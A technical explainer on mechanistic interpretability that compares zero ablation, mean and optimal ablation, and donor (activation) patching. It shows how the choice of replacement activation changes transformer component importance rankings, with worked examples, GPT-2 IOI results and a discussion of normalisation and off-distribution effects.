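# Donor patching versus zero ablation: how the replacement activation changes component importance rankings

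## What is being ranked, and what replaces the activation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers often want to know which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, and they usually test this by intervening. They run the network on an input, replace the activation of one part (the numbers that part produces) with other values, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for every part and rank the parts from the largest change in output to the smallest.

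Researchers replace a component's activation either with zeros (zero ablation) or with the activation the same component produced when the network ran on a second input, the donor (donor patching). Papers report the results of both methods as the component's importance, although the two methods put different values into the network.

### The residual stream

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a residual stream: the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Two kinds of layer add to it. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information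 from some token positions to others. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the stream at position $t$ changes from layer $\ell$ to the next by

$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The attention term is itself a sum of one vector from each head. GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A ranking of its components can therefore have 156 entries (144 heads and 12 MLP layers), or 24 if the researcher treats each attention layer as one component.

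After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For an attention-only model, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the logit of token $t$ as $L_t = x^\top W_U[:,t]$, where $x$ is the final state of the stream. Since $x$ is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with a term for each component. GPT-2 also rescales the stream just before this step, which makes the decomposition approximate. Each component's term is only its direct effect. Overwriting a component also changes the output indirectly, because later components take its output as input.

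### The task and the measure

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). An IOI sentence names two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops before the other name. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" is "John".

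The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

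Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to trust the logit difference over other measures. It cancels the effect of anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only signals that a name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that always adds one unit scores about one regardless of the other components. Probability is not linear in this way. By their account, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on where it started.

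An importance score is the change in this measure when one component is overwritten. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write it in the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by force. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $\mathcal{L}$ for the output measure, $x$ for the receiver (the input on which the model runs during the intervention), $n$ for the component and $v$ for the replacement vector, their definition becomes

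$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow v))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big).$$

They average this over many prompts and then take the absolute value, which affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, that push against the correct name. When they replaced the part of these heads' output that goes directly to the logits, the logit difference rose. Such heads rank near the top by the size of the effect, but at the bottom by how much removing them lowers the logit difference.

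### Four replacement vectors

The sentence above is the receiver, and the donor is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", whose correct next word is "Mary". The two prompts differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, so their positions match one to one. Let $a_h(x)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the final position when the model runs on input $x$.

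In donor patching, the researcher first runs the model on the donor and stores $a_h(\text{donor})$. The researcher then runs the model on the receiver, replaces $a_h(\text{receiver})$ with $a_h(\text{donor})$, and lets the run continue to the logits. The other three rules follow the same procedure with a different vector.

| Rule | Vector written in place of $a_h(\text{receiver})$ | Other inputs needed |
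|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The zero vector | None |
| Mean ablation | The average of $a_h$ over a stated set of inputs | The whole set |
| Resample ablation | $a_h$ on an input drawn at random | One per draw |
| Donor patching | $a_h$ on a donor that differs from the receiver in a stated way | One matched donor |

The new vector replaces the old one rather than being added to it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies the donor's value for one head at one position into the receiver's run, without overwriting any other head, position or MLP layer. Components after the patched head still compute their outputs from the changed stream, so the score includes the effect of those changes. The paper copies the value just before the head's output matrix. For a single head, this is equivalent to copying the finished vector, since the matrix is fixed. Overwriting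 a head at the final token is a different intervention from overwriting it at every token, and the two produce different scores.

Mean ablation is a response to doubts about zero ablation. Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" because later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names in place of the usual two, computed separately for each sentence template. Such an average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, but loses which name it was. Other researchers use optimal ablation, which fits the constant to do the least damage.

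Resample ablation and donor patching both insert a vector that the head produced on some input, but they differ in how the researcher picks that input. A random draw can differ from the receiver in topic, length and grammar at the same time. A matched donor differs in only one respect, so the score reflects that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates those that store the language of the prompt. The literature often uses the names of these methods interchangeably. Heimersheim and Nanda list resample ablation, interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, so a reader has to check what each paper copied and from where.

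All four rules can be seen as a single operation that takes the replacement vector from different sources. Kramár and colleagues describe zero ablation as the special case of resampling in which every draw is zero. But their own definition pairs each prompt with a second prompt, which they note rules out zero and mean ablation, whose vectors the network may never produce on any input.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports donor patching of every head and every MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, over ten pairs of tools. For each pair, the researchers ran requests that called for one tool and requests that called for the other. They replaced one component's output in the first run with its output from the second and recorded the change in the model's score for the first tool. Heads accounted for 80–88% of the summed effect, but mostly because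 there are far more heads than MLP layers. An average MLP layer had 1.94 times the effect of an average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen.

### Noising and denoising

A researcher can copy activations between two prompts in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, where it shows the behaviour of interest, and inserts an activation from the corrupted one. In denoising, the corrupted prompt is the receiver and the clean prompt is the donor. On the IOI pair, the logit difference starts well above zero in noising, and the researcher measures how far each replacement lowers it. In denoising, the model starts by giving "Mary" the higher logit, and the researcher measures how far each replacement shifts it back towards "John". Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a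 test of which are sufficient to restore it.

They stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, using a small logical circuit as an example. Suppose component C gives the right output only if A and B both supply correct information. Noising either one breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs correct information from only one of them, noising one has no effect, because the other is enough, while denoising either one restores the output.

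Like noising, zero ablation starts with a working run and damages one component, and it also misses the importance of a component that has a working substitute. Zero ablation should therefore be compared with noising, because the receiver, the starting logit difference and the state of every other component before the intervention are then identical, and only the inserted vector differs. Comparing zero ablation with denoising also changes the starting run, so in a circuit like the ones above, the two rankings could disagree even if a zero vector and a corrupted activation had exactly the same effect.

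Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so in denoising, a replacement that merely damages the model can lower that score and look like a partial recovery.

The two directions do sometimes agree. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched components on 71 prompt pairs, and the attention layer at layer 24 ranked first in both directions. Its noising score was about 0.56, compared with about 0.31 for the next attention layer. Software tends to offer all the options. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for studying models that score other models' answers. The library uses noising by default and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

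### Where the two practices come from

Zero ablation of attention heads began as a way to find out how many heads a trained transformer could lose. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured performance on the test set. In an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. When they removed many heads at once, chosen by a gradient-based estimate of importance, they could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Zero is the right replacement value for this purpose because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers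 Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the later use of head ablation as an interpretability method back to this work.

Donor patching has its roots in causal mediation analysis, which medical statisticians use to separate a drug's direct effect from its indirect effects, such as the effect of aspirin that patients take for a headache the drug causes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To measure how much of such a change passes through one component, they kept the original prompt and set only that component to its value on the edited prompt. This is donor patching with "The man said that" as the donor.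 For attention heads, they used other sentences and replaced the attention weights (how much a head draws on each token) instead of the output vector. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, to test what a representation contains. Its introductory example is a network that adds three digits. If some location holds the sum of the first two, then running the network on (1, 2, 3) while replacing that location's activation with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This tests whether the location carries a particular quantity that the rest of the network uses, rather than how much worse the network would do without the location. The test works only if the donor differs in that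 quantity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later gave the operation a general formal definition.

Zero ablation started from what a network can do without, and patching from what information passes through a given place. Researchers now use both to rank components, sometimes in the same study. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected heads by patching and then zeroed them as a check. Zeroing one set of selected heads cut accuracy with step-by-step prompting from 65.63% to zero. But zeroing heads from a control search that used random activations also cut accuracy, to 12.50% or 28.12% depending on the selection measure. This kind of check can show that a group of heads matters, but not that zeroing the heads one by one would rank them in the same order as patching.

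In a factual-recall experiment in *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer ranked first of 24 components when the replacement activations came from matched donors, but ninth under zero ablation. This result leaves open how often the two methods give the same order, and whether differences between their rankings reflect the model or the replacement vector.

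## Why can zero ablation and donor patching order the same components differently?

The two methods can rank components differently even in a network whose output is the sum of its components' contributions. Each score has an exact formula there, and the two formulas use different quantities.

### Level and contrast

Suppose the output measure, for example the logit difference, is a constant plus one term for each component:

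$$s(x) = c + \sum_i b_i\,a_i(x).$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is a single number measuring how much component $i$ writes on input $x$, and the fixed weight $b_i$ converts it into a change in the measure. A transformer's direct path to the logits is close to this sum, apart from the normalisation before the unembedding. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda breaks that normalisation into four steps, of which only the division by the standard deviation is non-linear. The sum covers only direct effects.

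With the other terms unchanged, overwriting $a_i(\text{receiver})$ with zero or with $a_i(\text{donor})$ moves the output by

$$\Delta_i^{\text{zero}} = -\,b_i\,a_i(\text{receiver}), \qquad \Delta_i^{\text{donor}} = b_i\,[a_i(\text{donor}) - a_i(\text{receiver})].$$

Zero ablation measures a component's contribution on the receiver, while donor patching measures that contribution minus the component's contribution on the donor. The two scores therefore differ by the donor contribution, $b_i\,a_i(\text{donor})$.

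The two methods can rank components in the same order even when they give them different scores. If every component's contribution on the donor were the exact opposite of its contribution on the original input, each component's contrast would be twice its level, and the order would stay the same. The order changes only if some components' contributions change much more than others in proportion to their levels.

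To make this precise, let $L_i$ and $C_i$ be the absolute sizes of component $i$'s level and contrast, and suppose that $i$ ranks above $j$ under zero ablation. They exchange places under donor patching when $C_j > C_i$. If none of these quantities is zero, the condition for a rank reversal is

$$\frac{C_j/L_j}{C_i/L_i} \;>\; \frac{L_i}{L_j} \;>\; 1.$$

The ratio $C/L$ is a component's change relative to its own level. If $i$ has three times the level of $j$, then $j$ overtakes $i$ only if the ratio for $j$ is more than three times the ratio for $i$.

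A component's zero-ablation score doesn't put bounds on its donor-patching score, or vice versa. A component that contributes 100 on both inputs has a level of 100 and a contrast of zero. If it instead contributes nothing on the receiver and 100 on the donor, its level is zero and its contrast is 100. A researcher therefore needs some information about the donor to infer even a rough range for the donor-patching score from the zero-ablation score.

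### A three-component example

This example has three components, with every $b_i$ equal to 1 and the constant $c$ equal to zero. The last three columns show how much each method lowers the output when it overwrites one component. The mean is over these two inputs.

| Component | Contribution on receiver | Contribution on donor | Zero ablation | Donor patching | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
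| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 7.5 | −2.7 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

Zero ablation gives the order A, B, C, and donor patching gives C, B, A. Each neighbouring pair meets the condition above. A's level is 2.5 times B's, but B changes by 200% of its level and A by 4%, so B's relative change is 50 times A's. B's level is four times C's, but C's relative change is six times B's.

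The two methods divide different quantities among the components. The zero-ablation scores add up to the whole output on the receiver (7.5 in the last row), while the donor-patching scores add up to the gap between the outputs on the two inputs (10.2). Component A accounts for two thirds of the output but only 2% of the gap.

In the IOI task, suppose the numbers are contributions to the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", where "John" is correct on the receiver and "Mary" is correct on the donor. A adds about 5 to this difference whichever name the sentence repeats. C adds almost nothing on the receiver and subtracts a large amount on the donor. A therefore contributes most of the model's preference for "John" on this receiver, while C contributes most of the change in the model's answer when the repeated name changes. A ranking by "importance" could refer to either contribution.

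Swapping the receiver and donor doesn't change the size of any contrast, so noising and denoising give the same ranking in an additive network. The swap can change the zero-ablation ranking, however. With the second sentence as the receiver, the levels are 4.8, 2.0 and 5.5, and that ranking becomes C, A, B.

Averaging over prompts can remove the disagreement. Researchers usually define the logit difference as the correct name minus the wrong one, so its sign flips between these two sentences. Zeroing A lowers this measure by 5.0 on the first sentence and raises it by 4.8 on the second, an average fall of 0.1. The average falls for B and C are 2.0 and 3.0. These averages are half the contrasts, so zero ablation now gives the same order as donor patching. This result requires mirrored pairs of prompts, and the signed scores must be averaged before taking the absolute value, as Kramár and colleagues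 do. Taking the absolute value on each prompt first gives 4.9, 2.0 and 3.0, which puts A back at the top. A paper therefore needs to state whether it took absolute values before or after averaging, so that readers can tell whether level and contrast explain a changed order. If the order still differs after signed averaging over mirrored pairs, something outside the additive model must be the cause.

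### Where mean ablation falls

Over the two inputs, the average contributions of A, B and C are 4.9, 0.0 and −2.5. Replacing the receiver's value with the average of the receiver's and the donor's moves it halfway towards the donor:

$$b_i\left[\frac{a_i(\text{receiver}) + a_i(\text{donor})}{2} - a_i(\text{receiver})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b_i\,[a_i(\text{donor}) - a_i(\text{receiver})].$$

Each component's mean-ablation score is thus half its donor-patching score, so the two methods rank the components in the same order. This holds for any number of components, but only if the network is additive and the reference set consists of this receiver and this donor.

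With a reference set of $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, mean ablation moves the output by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} b_i\,[a_i(x_k) - a_i(\text{receiver})],$$

which is the average result of donor patching with each member of the set as the donor. Those donors may differ from the receiver in ways that the original donor does not. Suppose a third input joins the set, on which A, B and C contribute −3.8, 3.0 and 5.0. The averages become 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and mean ablation lowers the output by 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. That is the order A, B, C again, the same as under zero ablation.

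A looked constant only because the two matched prompts share something it responds to. If A responds to the topic of the sentence, for instance, it will look constant across two sentences about a shop but change on a sentence about something else. A low donor-patching score rules out a large direct response to the difference between these two prompts, but not responses to other differences.

Mean ablation and resample ablation are closely related in the additive model. Suppose a researcher squares each change in the output and averages over many receivers, using the same set of inputs for the replacements. Write $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for the mean and variance of component $i$'s contribution over that set. The expected scores are then

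$$\text{mean: } \sigma_i^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma_i^2, \qquad \text{zero: } \sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2.$$

Resample ablation doubles every component's mean-ablation score, because the receiver's value and the randomly drawn value both vary, so the two methods rank components in the same order. Zero ablation adds the square of a component's average contribution to its mean-ablation score, so a component with a large average can rank first because of that term alone.

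Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the rest of the computation is linear and the loss is the squared change in the output. They add that most networks are highly non-linear in a component's value, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice. Even so, in their IOI comparison on GPT-2 small, mean ablation agreed more closely with donor patching than zero ablation did, as the additive model predicts, with rank correlations of 0.825 and 0.590 respectively.

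### Components that write the same thing on every input

Component A is close to the extreme case of a component that writes the same value $k$ on every input. Such a component's zero-ablation score is the size of $b_i k$, which can be arbitrarily large, but its score is zero under donor patching with any donor and under mean ablation with any reference set. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) use Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing this head could badly damage the model even though its output carries no information about the input.

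A constant of this kind needn't belong to any particular component. In the additive model, one can subtract $k$ from a component's contribution on every input and add $k$ to the constant $c$. This leaves the network's outputs and all the contrasts unchanged but lowers the component's level by $k$. Its zero-ablation score therefore depends partly on how much of the constant is assigned to that component rather than to $c$.

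Real attention heads allow the same move. In the transformer equations that Li and Janson give, a head adds a learned bias $b_V$ to every token's value vector, takes a weighted average of those vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias passes through the average unchanged, and the head adds $b_V W_O$ to the stream on every input. Researchers can move that constant from the head into the bias of the whole attention layer without changing what the network computes, as Bhargav and Gu did before analysing their model. Zeroing the head's output removes the constant if it is still in the head, but not if it has been moved to the layer's bias, so the same head can get two different zero-ablation scores. Its donor-patching score is the same in both cases because the constant cancels.

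This gives a concrete meaning to Wang and colleagues' complaint that zero is an arbitrary value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same complaint. It uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

In a model like GPT-2, donor patching also has no effect at positions before the matched prompts first differ, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The two IOI sentences are identical up to the second mention of a name, so every component writes the same vectors in both runs before that word. Zero ablation at those positions removes these vectors, including the information about the two names that later heads look up.

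Li and Janson make an exception for one such position, the padding token that starts every prompt. They do not replace the components' outputs at that token, even under zero ablation. Attention heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal, and Li and Janson regard it as part of the architecture because it can't distinguish one input from another.

The clearest measurements of near-constant values are of single numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries of the stream in LLaMA2-7B are very large and almost independent of the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, while a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.2. They overwrote these entries (at most four of roughly 40,000 in a short prompt) in the layer where they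 first appear and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Intervention on the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity on WikiText | LLaMA2-7B mean accuracy on five tasks | LLaMA2-13B perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries caused no loss. Zero ablation would therefore rank the massive stream entries far above the rest, while mean ablation would rank them near the bottom. Sun and colleagues did not patch from donors, but a standard deviation of about 5% of the mean suggests that most donors would supply nearly the same value. However, these are individual entries rather than whole heads or layers. Removing them also does damage largely through attention, which concentrates on the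 tokens that hold them, so the collapse involves much more than subtracting a constant from the logits.

There is less evidence for whole heads. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount. When they mean-ablated the middle layer's heads, using averages over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these heads' outputs depend little on the input and act roughly as a bias, although the error doubled from a very low starting point. They report no zero-ablation result for the same heads, so the gap between mean and zero ablation in this model is unknown.

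A forum post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, compares the two methods in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It measures the strength of an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 reduced the feature by 57%, the largest effect in the post, while replacing the head's output with its mean increased it by 7%. These results would fit a large, nearly constant output from head 3, which zeroing removes and mean replacement preserves. The post doesn't test for such an output, and attributes the gap to the network's reaction to a zero vector that never occurred in training.

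### Khemais's theorem

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turns the difference between level and contrast into a theorem about decisions. The July 2026 preprint studies a network whose output is a sum like the one above and whose answer depends only on whether that sum is positive or negative. The donor and the receiver are two inputs on which the output should have opposite signs. Suppose the receiver's output is a negative number $g$. Patching component $i$ flips the answer exactly when

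$$b_i\,[a_i(\text{donor}) - a_i(\text{receiver})] > -g,$$

and ablating it flips the answer exactly when

$$-\,b_i\,a_i(\text{receiver}) > -g.$$

The left-hand sides are the contrast and the negative of the level, and Khemais notes that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

He then constructs a case where the two methods disagree about every component. It has two or more components with $b_i = 1$, each contributing −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the constant makes the receiver's output −1. Patching any one component adds 1.5, which raises the output to 0.5 and flips the answer. Zeroing any one adds only 0.5, which raises the output to −0.5 and does not change the answer. A researcher who only patched would report that each component is sufficient to change the answer, while one who only ablated would report that none is necessary.

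Since the components in this construction are identical, they tie under both methods. The methods differ only in whether replacing a single component flips the answer. Khemais attributes this difference to redundancy, meaning that several components each carry enough contrast to flip the answer. But his numbers also produce it with only one component and a constant of −0.5. Patching that component raises the output from −1 to the donor's 0.5, which flips the answer, while zeroing it leaves the output at −0.5, which does not. The difference requires only that the donor's value moves the output across the boundary and zero does not. High patching scores alongside low ablation scores are therefore weak evidence of redundancy, and also of self-repair, since nothing in this model compensates for anything.

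### What the small transformers showed

Khemais tested the prediction on small transformers with four layers of four heads each. The networks read three key–value pairs, then a marker and a token, and had to output the value paired with the key that the token represented. The marker indicated whether the token was the key itself or a substitute from a fixed code, which the network had to decode first. The same question could therefore appear in either format with the same correct answer, and the two versions served as donor and receiver.

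In one of these networks, a patching search found that changing a single component, the first block's MLP layer, was enough to change the answer. Over 20 new prompt pairs, patching this layer moved the output by a median of 1.043 times the gap between receiver and donor, and changed the network's top answer in 85% of them. After Khemais ablated the same layer, the network still answered 57% of the receiver-format prompts correctly. Correct answers and answers that took the displayed token literally together made up 99.3% of the total, because the ablation had damaged the decoding step but left the lookup of values intact.

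Patching had a larger effect than ablation on this component, as the theorem allows. But 43% wrong answers is not a negligible effect, and the comparison covers only one component in one network, so it cannot show a ranking reversal. Khemais repeated some of his other checks on a second task with a smaller network, but he did not repeat this comparison.

He also reads a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but his own construction doesn't support this. With two identical components, patching either one closes only half the gap between receiver and donor. In an additive network, a single patch can overshoot the donor's output only if the contrasts of all the other components sum to a shift in the opposite direction. In a real transformer, changes in later layers' outputs could also produce a 4% overshoot.

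One difference between Khemais's ablation and the zero ablation of the previous sections is that he edits the network's weights instead of overwriting an activation during a run. This makes no difference to the result for a single component. He proves that removing a direction from the component's output weights gives the same values throughout the network as removing it from the activation and recomputing everything downstream. In five trained networks, the two methods differed by at most 0.0000077 logits, which is rounding error.

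The more important difference is that his edit removes only the few directions in which the component's activations differ most between the two formats, up to four for a head and eight for an MLP layer, and leaves the rest of the component's output in place. The 57% is therefore not a zero-ablation score for the whole MLP layer. Zeroing the layer's entire output could have done more damage, especially if the layer also writes a large constant.

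### The assumptions behind the result

The theorem makes three assumptions. The components' contributions add up, each along a fixed direction. Deleting one contribution leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The answer depends on the sum through a linear function. Khemais also assumes that the components occupy only a few directions of the residual stream, but he says that none of his proofs uses this. The theorem is not specific to transformers.

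His small networks satisfy the linearity assumption exactly because, unlike GPT-2 and most current language models, they have no normalisation step before the unembedding. But the assumption that everything else stays the same fails even in his networks. An MLP layer takes the output of the heads in its block as input, so ablating a head changes what that MLP layer writes.

Khemais ablated 39 sets of components across five networks and compared the additive model's predicted answers with the actual ones. The predictions became less accurate as the interaction between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. On the second task the correlation was −0.90 over 15 sets. In the first 14 sets he had found an apparent cutoff below which the additive model could be trusted, but he withdrew it after finding nine violations in the full 39. The size of the interaction is therefore a rough guide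 to how far to trust the additive model, but it gives no threshold that carries over from one network to another.

Level and contrast still matter when comparing the two methods, because they describe how each method changes the component's own direct contribution. Each method also has indirect effects through later components, which can respond differently to a zero vector than to a donor's activation, even when two overwritten components have the same level and contrast.

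## What else does each replacement disturb in the network?

The indirect effects that the additive model leaves out depend partly on what information the replacement vector carries to later layers.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a model's predictions. Deletion removes the information about the input that the component's original output carried. Spoofing inserts other information, which can make the rest of the network process the input as though it were a different one. The inserted information can also contradict the outputs of the untouched components, which puts later layers in a state that never arose in training.

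Suppose a head in the IOI task indicates which name the sentence repeats. Zeroing the head deletes this information completely, because the zero vector is the same for every sentence. Zeroing may also spoof, if the head's output is never close to zero on real text and later layers respond to zero as an extreme value. Replacing the output with one from a random input also deletes the information, but it adds information about another sentence, perhaps about names that don't occur in this one.

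A matched donor adds the information that "John" is the repeated name. This is also spoofing, but it is intentional, because the researcher wants to see whether the answer changes to "Mary". The two sentences are otherwise the same, so the new vector conflicts with the other components only about which name repeats. Li and Janson give this as the main reason researchers use matched donors so widely.

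Donor patching deletes only part of the information in the original activation, because the donor's activation still carries whatever the donor and receiver sentences share, such as the fact that they are about Mary, John and a store. Li and Janson call a replacement a total ablation if it is independent of the input, as with zero, mean and resample ablation. Donor patching is only a partial ablation, because the researcher chooses the donor to fit the receiver.

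### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want an importance score to measure how much worse the model would do without the component, even if the rest of the network received the most favourable replacement. A replacement that does more harm than this overstates the component's importance. Their optimal ablation therefore uses the constant vector that does the least harm. For component $n$, let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the vector $a$ replaces its output on every input:

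$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow a)),\ \mathcal{M}(x)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a).$$

Here $D$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. The vector $a^*$ is the optimal constant, and $g(a^*)$ is the component's score.

No total ablation can give a smaller loss. Suppose a method draws its replacement $A$ at random, independently of the input. Once the draw has come out as some vector $a$, the inputs still have their usual distribution, so the average loss for that draw is $g(a)$. The method's overall loss is the average of these values, and an average can't be smaller than the minimum:

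$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ \ge\ g(a^*).$$

Zero and mean ablation are the special case in which $A$ always takes the same value. The proof doesn't cover donor patching, where the replacement depends on the input.

The optimal constant $a^*$ has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the resulting loss for the median component was 11.1% of the zero-ablation loss, 17.7% of the resample-ablation loss and 33.0% of the mean-ablation loss. By their definition, the extra loss under the other methods is due entirely to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero does. They acknowledge that the optimal constant may also spoof a little, because every possible value might convey something to later layers.

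The excess can change the ranking because nothing in the method makes it the same fraction of the loss for every component. For example, a head that writes the same large vector on every input has an optimal loss of zero, because the best replacement is that vector, so its whole zero-ablation score is excess.

For donor patching, the corresponding median ratio was 88.9%, much closer to the optimal loss. But these donors replaced the original names with random, distinct ones, so they didn't support either of the receiver's names. A donor that changes the repeated name pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer, so the 88.9% figure may not apply to that kind of donor.

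### Activations the network does not normally produce

An off-distribution activation is an internal state unlike those the network produces on ordinary inputs. For example, Sun and colleagues created one by zeroing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations.

Donor patching inserts a vector that the component did produce, but it can still create an unusual state because the network's other activations come from a different input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$, both of which lie on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They extend the proof to almost any shape,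 the exception being a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of coordinates occurs naturally. Similarly, if two attention heads' outputs vary together on real text, patching only one of them can give a combination that no text produces.

Grant and colleagues also measured this effect for three methods: shifting activations along the difference between two averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. But these methods differ from replacing whole components, so the measurements don't show whether zeroing a head moves the network further off-distribution than patching that head does.

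A replacement can put the network in an unusual state without distorting the component's score. If the shift lies in directions that have no effect on later layers, the output is the same with or without it, and Grant and colleagues call the shift harmless. They call a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the component's usual role, or change as the researcher expected but by a different route.

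*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and how Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. So knowing that an activation is off-distribution isn't enough to tell whether the component is ranked wrongly.

### Normalisation

Replacing one component's output can change the effect of all the others through normalisation. GPT-2 divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the unembedding. Zeroing a component with a large output usually reduces that standard deviation, so every other contribution becomes larger.

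In the three-component example from the previous section, the contributions of A, B and C on the receiver sum to 7.5. Suppose that zeroing A reduces the standard deviation by 20%. The remaining 2.5 then becomes 2.5 / 0.8 = 3.1, so the output falls by 4.4 instead of 5.0. Suppose also that a fourth component writes a large vector with no direct effect on the two names' logits, and that zeroing it reduces the standard deviation by the same 20%. The output then rises from 7.5 to 9.4, which gives the fourth component a score of 1.9 in absolute size, nearly equal to B's 2.0. Replacing its vector with a donor's vector of similar length would leave the standard deviation almost unchanged, so the component would score close to zero.

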